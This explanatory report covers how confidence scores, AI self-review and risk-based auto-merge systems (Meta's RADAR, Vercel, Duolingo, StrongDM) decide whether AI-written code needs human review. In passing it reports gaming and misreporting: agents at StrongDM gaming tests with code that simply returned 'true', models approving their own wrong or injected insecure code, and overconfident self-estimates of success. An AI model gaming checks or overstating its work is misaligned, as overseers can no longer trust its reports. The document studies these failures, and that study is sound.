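Local curves made a real difference only for reviewers' requests. For security fixes, the calibration error was low from the start, but the score had hardly any skill, so it would help little in choosing which fixes to check. The gains are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many cluster settings and reported the ones that scored best. In a follow-up, they needed 20% to 40% of the new data, or roughly 180 to 360 labelled edits, to find those settings.

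A case study tested how a team could use the scores by discarding every edit below a threshold and measuring how many of the rest were correct. If a score is calibrated, the edits left by a threshold of 0.7 should be correct at least 70% of the time. With the average and the length-corrected product, no bug fix scored above 0.44, so a team could not have used a higher threshold. With the fine-grained scores and local curves, the highest usable threshold was 0.73. For reviewers' requests, it rose from about 0.24 to 0.90 with the minimum. A team would also need to know how many edits remain above its threshold, since a filter that keeps five in a thousand saves little work.

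The study measured success without running tests. One measure required an exact match with the developers' edit, which rejects good alternatives. Another gave credit for any edit that moved the code closer to the developers' version, even if the code still didn't work. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. The calibration errors and thresholds depend on the models and on how success was measured, but the explanation for why averages fail does not.

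### Guarantees instead of scores

A calibrated score describes how often similar code has been correct in the past. A team that uses the score to decide which code to accept may prefer a guarantee, such as "at most 5% of the changes above this threshold are wrong". Statistical methods can provide such a guarantee, with a stated chance that it is false.

Suppose a team thoroughly checks a random sample of 45 past changes that scored above 0.95 and finds them all correct. If 5% or more of such changes were wrong, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. The team can therefore conclude with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If one change in the sample is faulty, the team needs a sample of 77 to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, it needs a sample of 230 with no faults.

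The calculation assumes that the team chose its threshold in advance. If the team tries twenty thresholds and keeps the one with the best record, some will look safer than they are by chance. A framework called Learn Then Test corrects for this by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis and requiring stronger evidence when there are many.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, use this framework in a system called RisCoSet. Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole program, it cuts out the doubtful part and guarantees that the rest can be completed into a correct program. For the digit-shifting function, it might remove the comparison and return:

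```python
    if ___:
        return digits[::-1]
```

Filling the gap with `shift > len(digits)` makes the function correct, so this partial program would count as a success.

RisCoSet limits the total uncertainty of the code it keeps, where a token's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of its probability. It removes as little code as possible to stay within the limit. It then applies the same limit to a set of past problems with known correct solutions and counts how often the remaining code fits none of a problem's solutions. It repeats this for many limits and uses the highest one that passes the statistical test. If none passes, it gives no answer.

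The guarantee held in experiments on three collections of short exercises, and the method removed less code than earlier ones. At strict settings, though, it still removed most of the program. These results are for MBPP, one of the collections, using a cheaper version of the method that accepts some of the past solutions as correct without running their tests:

| Guaranteed share that can be completed correctly | Observed share | Code removed |
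|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

An empty program can always be completed correctly, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how much code is kept. At 85.5%, a programmer would have to rewrite nearly three quarters of the solution. The exercises are short and the models are from 2024. Stronger models might allow much more of the code to be kept.

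These guarantees are also averages. The error rate could be below 5% across all changes but 30% among, for example, the few that alter a database. A team that cares about database changes has to sample them separately.

### When the codebase or the model changes

Both rescaling and guarantees assume that new code resembles the code in the sample. Suppose the team in the earlier example, with its rescaled scores of 0.75 and 0.5, uses its agent on an unfamiliar codebase. The agent's success rate falls to 50% in the higher-scoring group and 25% in the lower one. AUROC barely changes, from 0.63 to 0.625, because the higher-scoring group still succeeds more often. But the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25, and the skill falls from 0.066 to −0.20. The scores still rank the changes usefully, but as probabilities they are now less accurate than giving every change the new average success rate.

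The same thing happens with real data. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a Platt curve on one collection of function-writing exercises and used it on another, the skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted the curve on line completions in real projects and used it on function-writing exercises, the skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. GPT-3.5 succeeded on about a third of the line completions but about two thirds or more of the exercises. Lin and colleagues found that the reviewers' requests in their test data differed noticeably from those in their training data, which is one reason a single curve did so badly there.

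The ranking often carries over to new data better than the calibration. Gros and Devanbu applied a probe trained only on code to a set of true and false answers in ordinary prose. Its AUROC was still 0.72, but its scores were too high. Rescaling them on the new data corrected this and brought the skill to 0.07.

Changing the model also makes an old calibration curve inaccurate. With the same prompt, the calibration error of stated line probabilities was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, so a correction fitted to one would be wrong for the other. Upgrading to a better agent can make old scores too low, which is safer than scores that are too high but sends reviewers to code that no longer needs their attention.

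The remedy is to collect fresh outcomes and refit the curve after every major change of model or codebase. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 labelled examples before rescaling gave any positive skill, and that results kept improving with hundreds of examples. A busy team may make that many changes in a few weeks, but finding out whether each one was correct can take much longer, since some defects appear only after months of use. Test results are available at once, but fitting a score to them treats any faulty code that passes as correct. If no test shifts 12 by 2, for example, the faulty digit-shifting function is recorded as correct, and the refitted curve gives functions like it a higher score.

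## Asking an agent whether a change is correct

Most of the scores in the previous section apply to a line, a function or a single edit. A coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and edit several parts of a program before it submits a change, and the reviewer would like one score for the whole change. The simplest way to get one is to ask a model how likely the change is to be correct.

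A team can ask the agent whether its change is correct, in the same conversation where it did the work. The team can also start a new conversation with the same model and show it only the request and the change, or give both to a different model. As with tests, a new conversation leaves out any earlier misreading of the request, but the same model may misread it the same way again.

### In the same conversation or a new one

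Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for SWE-bench problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. In a new conversation, the ratings almost perfectly separated fixes that passed the tests from fixes that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings of wrong fixes rose more than those of correct ones, so the two became harder to tell apart.

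Models were more lenient when reviewing code that appeared in the conversation as their own earlier reply, and this bias was strongest when they had written the code themselves. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. In one security experiment, planted comments had led models to write insecure code, and the bias made them five times as likely to approve it. A team can easily avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for every review.

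### Estimates before, during and after the work

A new conversation helped much less on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. They then asked separate runs of the same model to estimate the probability that the work would succeed. These runs could read and search the project but couldn't execute code.

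Some runs gave an estimate before the work began, with only the task and the project to go on. Others saw the agent's progress a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, or saw the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to look for bugs in the finished change before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets:

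| When the model gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Every average estimate is well above the actual success rate, and the AUROC after the work is close to chance. All nine sets of estimates had worse Brier scores than if every change had been given the model's average success rate. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

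The difference from Khullar and colleagues' 0.99 is probably due to the tasks. Their models wrote each fix in a single step from files they were given, so many failures may have been easy to spot. Kaddour and colleagues' agents worked for up to about 15 minutes and could correct obvious mistakes before finishing.

Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished change did. The difference was within the margin of error for each model, but it was in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the model being tested identified that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine, and it estimated a 45% chance of success. After reviewing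 the finished change, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

The estimates made during the work would not have helped a team decide when to stop a run. They fell as the work progressed, with Claude's average dropping from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last. But they fell in successful runs too, and Claude's fell slightly more in those than in unsuccessful ones.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

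The bug-finding prompt lowered all three models' estimates and brought them closer to the actual success rates. It worked well on a one-line change to Open Library, an online book catalogue, that was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer found that the line followed the pattern of similar identifiers and gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that the function that builds the output would still omit the identifier. It gave the change a 25% chance of being correct, and the change did fail.

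A model's average estimate can fall without its judgement improving if the model becomes more doubtful about everything. The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 percentage points for changes that passed the tests and by 12 for changes that failed, so it added no useful information. Platt scaling can make the same correction without a longer review. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates, it reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled scores would mostly stay near the 35% average.

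The prompt may have improved the other two models' judgement. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed changes and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Neither difference was statistically significant in a sample of this size. The longer review cost about 52 cents per change instead of 23, which is a small price if the benefit is real.

### Faulty tests and newer models

Some of these changes may have been correct, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. But faulty tests can't explain all of the overconfidence. Even if the tests for 30 of the 100 tasks had wrongly rejected a correct change from every model, the true success rates would be at most 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the average estimates after the work. Wrong test results also add noise to AUROC, so the models may have ranked their changes somewhat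 better than the table suggests.

The three models are also out of date. The best models now pass about 80% of this benchmark's tasks, so a model whose estimates still averaged 77% would no longer look overconfident, even if it were no better at telling good changes from bad ones.

More recent evidence suggests the difficulty remains. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three ways of prompting agents for their confidence all gave estimates above the actual success rate. It recommends using such estimates only for ranking unless a team has rescaled them. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, the ten newer models that reviewed finished code were right only 53% of the time.

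### Confidence from internal activations

A model's activations may contain information that its stated estimate leaves out. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes to predict whether a whole agent run would succeed. They used 200 tasks in a Linux command shell, 1,014 database questions and 971 short Python exercises, with up to ten steps per task. The agents ran on three open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

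The more successful of the two methods records the final layer's activations at the end of each action, such as a command or a database query. It averages these activations, leaving out those from the action that submits the answer, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. Logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability of success. The other method measures how far and how steadily the activations move from one step to the next.

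Mammen and colleagues compared the probes with two scores based on token probabilities, across nine combinations of model and task type. The average probability over the run did little better than guessing in most combinations, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70. A score that also tracked how the probabilities changed from step to step reached 0.58 to 0.80, and the better probe in each combination reached 0.70 to 0.84. The probe based on actions beat both token-based scores in eight combinations, and the other probe did so in the ninth.

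The probes also gave useful probabilities. The published Brier scores and success rates imply a skill score of roughly 0.07 to 0.31 for the better probe. The study didn't compare the probes with the model's stated estimates, so it can't show how much a probe would improve on asking the model.

It isn't known whether a probe trained on one model or type of task would work on another. Mammen and colleagues always trained and tested each probe on the same model and task type, though on separate tasks. Gros and Devanbu's probes for lines of code performed much worse on GitHub projects when trained only on exercises, so a team will probably need to collect labelled runs of its own agent. It also needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial providers don't offer. Once trained, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a run.

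### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI review tools usually comment on particular problems in a change, so researchers can check whether the tools find a known defect. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs from SWE-bench Verified and used the projects' histories to find the pull request that introduced each one. They kept 174 cases in which a language model judged that a reviewer could infer the defect from the code. They gave the original pull requests to eight review agents, built from four models, and to Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist.

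The best agents found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some other way. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments seemed sensible would overestimate how many bugs it catches. The two strongest agents found nearly half of the high-severity defects and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

Having an agent criticise and revise its own review helped all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and on which language model scored the results. One of the scoring models agreed with the majority of three developers on 72% of a sample of reviews, but the developers often disagreed with one another too. Finding a third of the defects is not necessarily worse than human reviewers would do, because these defects had already reached the main branch.

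The models in that study date from before mid-2026. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested the newer Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. Shen and colleagues varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering:

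| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
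| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Agents caught more wrong changes at higher effort settings, but missed at least 45% of them at every setting. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without writing any reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

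What these rates mean for a team depends on how many incoming changes are wrong. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. Without a reviewer, 83% of accepted changes would be correct. With Opus at medium effort, 91% would be correct, and about two thirds of its rejections would be justified, so a rejection is well worth investigating. Most rejections of wrong changes also included a description of the defect that the stricter tests had detected, so a person would know where to start.

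The miss rates may be too high, because the stricter tests sometimes checked for behaviour that the bug report didn't require. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, found that this was true for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Without those 32, the study no longer shows a clear benefit from high effort for any of the three models. But Opus 5.5 did worse as a reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's study, where it accepted 77% of wrong implementations, so a single miss rate can't describe how a model will do on every codebase.

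Django may also be an unusual test because Opus has memorized parts of it. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that weren't in the reports. This didn't seem to make it a better reviewer. It accepted 71% of wrong changes when its reasoning relied on memory of the fix and 46% otherwise, though the difficulty of the changes could explain the difference.

Repeating a review is unlikely to catch much more. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. The sample is small, but it suggests Opus's mistakes are fairly consistent.

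### Whether a different model reviews better

If a model's mistakes are consistent, a different model might catch some of them. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a new run of the same model or the other one inspected it and returned a final program. The reviewer could keep the original or change it, but couldn't run any code. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests:

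| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs fixed 26 and broke 5. GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's programs did more harm than good, fixing 3 and breaking 13. In one case it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. So review by a different model helped only when the reviewer was the stronger of the two on these problems. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably by reviewing them, so much of the benefit came from having any second review.

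Some of the fixes were trivial, such as removing formatting marks that had stopped the testing system from reading a program. The harm from GPT-5.5's reviews also came from letting the reviewer rewrite the code. If it could only comment, or if the team reran its tests after every rewrite, a bad review would do less damage.

Models can also be lenient with their own code even in a new conversation. Cuadron and Gupta found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to find, so this doesn't prove favouritism. Four of the ten reviewing models showed no clear difference between how often they accepted their own wrong code and how often they accepted other models'.

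A model may rate its own changes higher than another model's because they are better. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's changes succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models may have been responding to real differences in quality.

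Documentation also influences an agent's judgement. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short exercises. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time if one of the two was its own, and 76% of the time if neither was. Standardising the code's appearance eliminated Claude's preference for its own work. A clear description can make a wrong change more convincing to a reviewing agent from any company.

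On this evidence, a team should choose the reviewer that finds the most defects in its own code, whether or not it comes from a different company. It can test the candidates on past changes that contained bugs and others that caused no trouble. The test needs both kinds because a tool that objects to every change would catch every bug.

### How teams use AI review

In the LeadDev survey mentioned earlier, sponsored by the review-tool vendor CodeRabbit, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written. According to Kerner, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it was merged.

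The survey also found that 74% of respondents always or usually had a person verify what an AI review tool flagged. That protects against false alarms but not against missed defects, and in Shen and colleagues' study the reviewers missed wrong changes far more often than they rejected correct ones. A team can estimate how many defects its tool misses by recording the bugs that reach production and checking whether the tool had flagged them. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked such bugs.

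## Deciding which changes can merge without human review

A team needs to estimate how likely a change is to be defective after passing all the checks described so far, and then decide whether it is worth paying a person to read it. Every check misses some defects, but none has to be reliable on its own for the team to make this estimate.

### Combining the results of several checks

Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 20% are defective, and a check catches 70% of the defective changes but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

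| Stage | Defective changes left | Correct changes left | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one check | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| After a second, independent check of equal quality | 18 | 722 | 2.4% |
| After a second check that misses the same faults | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |

An independent second check catches 70% of the 60 defective changes that remain, which leaves 18. A second check that misses the same faults as the first catches none of the 60. The last row assumes that this check also raises the same false alarms as the first. If it flags other correct changes instead, the share of passing changes that are defective rises slightly, to 7.7%.

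The general formula uses the share of changes that are defective before the check (*d*), the share of defects it catches (*c*) and its false alarm rate (*f*):

share defective after passing = *d*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

A team can apply the formula again for each further check, but *c* and *f* must then describe the changes that reach that check. If the second check catches only 35% of the defects that the first one missed, the share falls to 5.1% instead of 2.4%. The team can measure this by running both checks on past changes with known defects and counting how many defects the second check catches among those the first one missed.

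Checks that work in different ways, such as a type checker and a property-based test, are less likely to miss the same faults than several copies of one AI model. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a process at Anthropic in which Claude agents look for bugs in each change and other agents vote on every finding. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) objects that the voters share blind spots because they are all Claude. On one coding task paddo gave the models, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

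After each Claude review, paddo has a model from another company review the same change. Five weeks of logs contain 51 cases in which both reviews covered the same change, and in 29 of them the other model found a serious bug that Claude then accepted as real. These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Because paddo didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, part of the gain may come from having any second review.

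### Comparing the cost of a review with its benefit

A review is worth its cost when:

probability of a defect × share of defects that review catches × cost of a defect > cost of the review

Suppose that a reviewer catches 60% of the remaining defects, that a defect costs $2,000 if it reaches users, and that a review costs $60. A change that has passed one check has a 7.3% chance of being defective, so reviewing it saves an average of $88, which is more than the review costs. After two independent checks, the chance is 2.4% and the average saving is $29, so it is cheaper to merge the change without review. The two options cost the same when the chance is 5%.

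The answer depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Change | Chance of a defect | Share that review catches | Cost of a defect | Average saving from review | Decision at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature, one check | 7.3% | 60% | $2,000 | $88 | Review |
| Ordinary feature, two independent checks | 2.4% | 60% | $2,000 | $29 | Merge unread |
| Payment code, two independent checks | 2.4% | 60% | $50,000 | $730 | Review |
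| Internal documentation, no check | 20% | 60% | $50 | $6 | Merge unread |
| Ordinary feature, one check, weaker reviewer | 7.3% | 20% | $2,000 | $29 | Merge unread |

Changes differ far more in how much harm a defect would do than in how likely they are to contain one, so it makes sense that most of the systems that companies have built sort changes mainly by what they touch and how much harm they could do.

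A 60% catch rate may be too high for human reviewers. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) used Claude to turn 4,176 review comments from one open-source team into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged changes. Individual reviewers had raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the changes they reviewed, with a median of around 20%, the rate in the last row of the table. Reviewers raised 43% of the problems that required judgement, such as handling several tasks at once. At that rate, reviewing an ordinary feature after one check saves $63, barely more than the review costs.

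Many of the problems in Cate's count were missing tests or style lapses, which rarely cost $2,000. Claude could trace 345 missed problems forward, for six weeks at most. Of these, 20 were followed by a fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same changes. The rule needs a catch rate for serious defects that have already passed the automated checks. Few teams have measured this rate, though they could estimate it from past incidents, as they can for an AI reviewer.

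The rule also counts only the errors that a review prevents. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), a post about practice at the credit-card company Imprint, lists three other purposes of review: sharing knowledge, preventing malicious changes and meeting compliance obligations. Imprint's documented controls still require an independent person to review changes in some of its repositories. A low estimated probability of a defect can't override that requirement, although a company can revise its controls with its auditors.

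### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score uses a machine-learning model to predict whether a change will cause a production incident. This differs from a confidence score, which estimates whether the code is correct. A change to a login system can cause an outage even if the code is correct, while a wrong label on an internal page is a defect that carries little risk.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), which introduced the score, describes models trained on past changes that had caused severe faults. The aim was to hold back a small share of changes but catch a much larger share of severe faults. Depending on its score, a change could go ahead at any time, wait until after the weekend, or face one of two stricter gates for medium and high impact on users. Language models tuned for the task caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many severe faults as the simpler statistical model Meta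 was using.

Meta first used the score to help decide which changes could merge during a code freeze, when a company stops most changes to avoid disruption. About 20 features at Meta now use it. Meta (2025) also planned to have AI agents make risky changes safer and explain why a change received its score.

Prime Video has developed a similar model for use during live events, when it blocks every change even though only about 5% of commits have historically caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model flagged 79% of the risky commits in data it had not seen, and that 93% of the commits it flagged were risky. If those rates hold when 5% of commits are risky, about 1.1% of the commits it clears would still cause an incident. The model predicts risk from the edited code alone, because Prime Video's services change too quickly for their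 history to be a reliable predictor.

### How RADAR decides

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Meta combines this score with other checks. Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people. Meta built it because the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

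RADAR begins by classifying each change by its source:

| Source of the change | Condition for entering | Risk score required |
|---|---|---|
| Script that rewrites code in a fixed way | A person has approved the script | None |
| Script that uses an AI model | A person has approved its configuration | Usually among the safest 20% |
| AI agent following a preset maintenance task | Good record over 60 days, with no incidents | Among the safest 50% for tasks with strong records, 20% for others |
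| Human author | Suitable role or experience, and a team on call for problems | Among the safest 5% by default |

Changes from an approved fixed script skip the later checks, because the script does the same thing every time. To qualify, a preset AI task must have enough merged changes, few reverts and few rejections by people. Two tasks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a worse record. Meta permanently bars some tasks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas.

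Static rules then exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and anything that requires an additional review. Changes by human authors must also avoid forbidden phrases and file paths. Next, RADAR compares the Diff Risk Score with the threshold for the change's source. The thresholds are percentiles, so P20 admits the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk.

An AI reviewer then reads the code. It sorts each edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code, adding log messages or reformatting, and looks for signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security weakness or a large structural change. Approval requires a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no sign of risk. Adams and colleagues don't report whether this confidence is calibrated.

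Before merging, a change must also pass deterministic validation, a set of checks with fixed pass-or-fail rules. For changes written by people, the tests and other CI results must be in an allowed state. Changes from automated sources then wait for a set period, during which anyone can reject them. Daily caps, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per preset task, limit the damage a faulty task can do before somebody notices.

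A human author's change that passes all the checks can merge before a person reviews it. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that review. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

In some places, the layers give less protection than you would expect from their number. One organisation within Meta has set its risk threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score filters out almost nothing, leaving most of the filtering to the AI reviewer. That reviewer is also a language model checking changes that language models wrote, and Adams and colleagues don't measure how often it misses the same faults that those models miss.

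### What RADAR's results establish

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and at its peak it handled 25,000 a day. People reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at one fiftieth of the rate.

These ratios don't show that skipping human review is safe, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble under any kind of review. Sorting changes by risk can by itself produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With 100,000 changes and 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 60 incidents and the other 90,000 would cause 40. The incident rate for unflagged changes would be less than a thirteenth of the rate for flagged ones, even if every change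 got the same review. RADAR uses several more filters in addition to a risk score.

To find the effect of dropping review, Meta would have to send a random half of the changes RADAR approved to human reviewers and compare the outcomes with the other half. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, but add that experts examined all the incidents and judged that human review would not have detected any of them. That is relevant evidence, though it relies on people judging after the fact what a reviewer would have noticed.

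The rates also cover all changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge itself. If none of these had reached production by another route, the revert rate among merged changes would be about half that of other changes instead of one third. Many probably did merge after human review, so the true figure could be between one third and one half.

The evidence on thresholds is even weaker. Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate was 60% afterwards, but the paper doesn't report the earlier rate. Its safety figures cover the whole period, so they can't show whether incidents became more common after Meta relaxed the threshold.

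Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". That can't be right, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. They also report that the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

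### Smaller systems and better comparisons

Meta's approach has spread to open-source software. PyTorch (2026), a machine-learning library that began at Meta, announced plans in May for its own version of RADAR. Only maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files would be eligible, because the system depends on trusting the author. By November the tool, GreenLight, was approving maintainers' changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that GitHub had by then let its Copilot reviewer approve changes as well as comment on them.

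The language-learning company Duolingo uses a more limited system. A bot gives each change a risk score and approves about 10% of them without human review, according to *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026), the abstract of a QCon London talk by Duolingo engineer Sarah Deitke. The company first ran AI training sessions and office hours for its more than 300 engineers, and Deitke says winning their trust was harder than tuning the model.

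According to the abstract, the system halved the time developers wait. The published description of the talk, Deitke (2026), in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, reports that merge time fell by a third, from 18 hours to 12, so the two figures probably measure different things. Approving a tenth of changes instantly would cut the average by only about two hours if those changes had previously taken as long as the rest. The remaining saving would have to come from shorter queues or other improvements. The description also reports that defect rates did not rise, but gives no figures.

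A comparison at the web-hosting company Vercel comes closer to a fair test of skipping review. In its largest repository, a language model labels each change as low or high risk, and low-risk changes can merge without human review. Changes to login systems, payments, security and infrastructure count as high risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) compares low-risk changes that skipped review with low-risk changes that somebody reviewed anyway. Vercel reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and 2 of the 513 reviewed ones.

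This comparison removes much of the difference in risk that makes RADAR's ratios hard to interpret. Some of it remains, because engineers could request a review and may have done so when they were unsure about a change. The numbers are also small. If the unreviewed changes had the same underlying revert rate as the reviewed ones, Vercel would expect between two and three reverts among them, and would see none about 7% of the time. The result is consistent with review preventing few reverts of low-risk changes, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has noticed yet.

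Vercel's classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk. It labels the other 7–8% as low risk, so some could merge unread. Two fixed rules reduce this danger by requiring human review of changes to protected paths and of any change to 100 or more files. The only incident that led to a rollback during the trial came from a change that the classifier had correctly labelled high risk and that a person had reviewed and approved.

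*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports revert rates of 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. These rates are hard to interpret because they compare who wrote the code, not how it was approved. Agents also write over 93% of the company's changes, so the few that people still write may be the hardest. In an earlier pilot, Intercom reverted none of just over 100 changes that its AI reviewer had approved, which is consistent with a true revert rate as high as 3%.

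Intercom's AI reviewer doesn't approve large changes, which encourages authors to split them up. Imprint limits size too, but its limit for a "small change" is 1,000 lines. The author must also have merged at least ten changes to the same service, the change can't touch shared libraries, and the AI reviewer must have found no serious problem. The agent that approves these changes can only approve them or do nothing. Imprint doesn't let it comment because the company had seen reviewers elsewhere just pass on what an AI tool had written.

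The Claude Code team uses a classifier to assign each change zero, one or two human approvers, though changes to some files always need at least one. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share of them that was reverted fell by over 40%. The total number of reverts may therefore have barely changed. The models and the review process were both improving during those months, so the figures can't show which lowered the share.

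### The software factory

Some programmers think no human should read the code. StrongDM, a security-software company, set up a team on this principle in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, gives the team's two rules as "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and describe how users should be able to use the product, and agents work until the software behaves as described.

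McCarthy reports that the team's agents soon gamed ordinary tests, for example with code that simply returned "true". The team therefore keeps its scenarios, which describe user tasks, outside the codebase, where they work like hidden tests. It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

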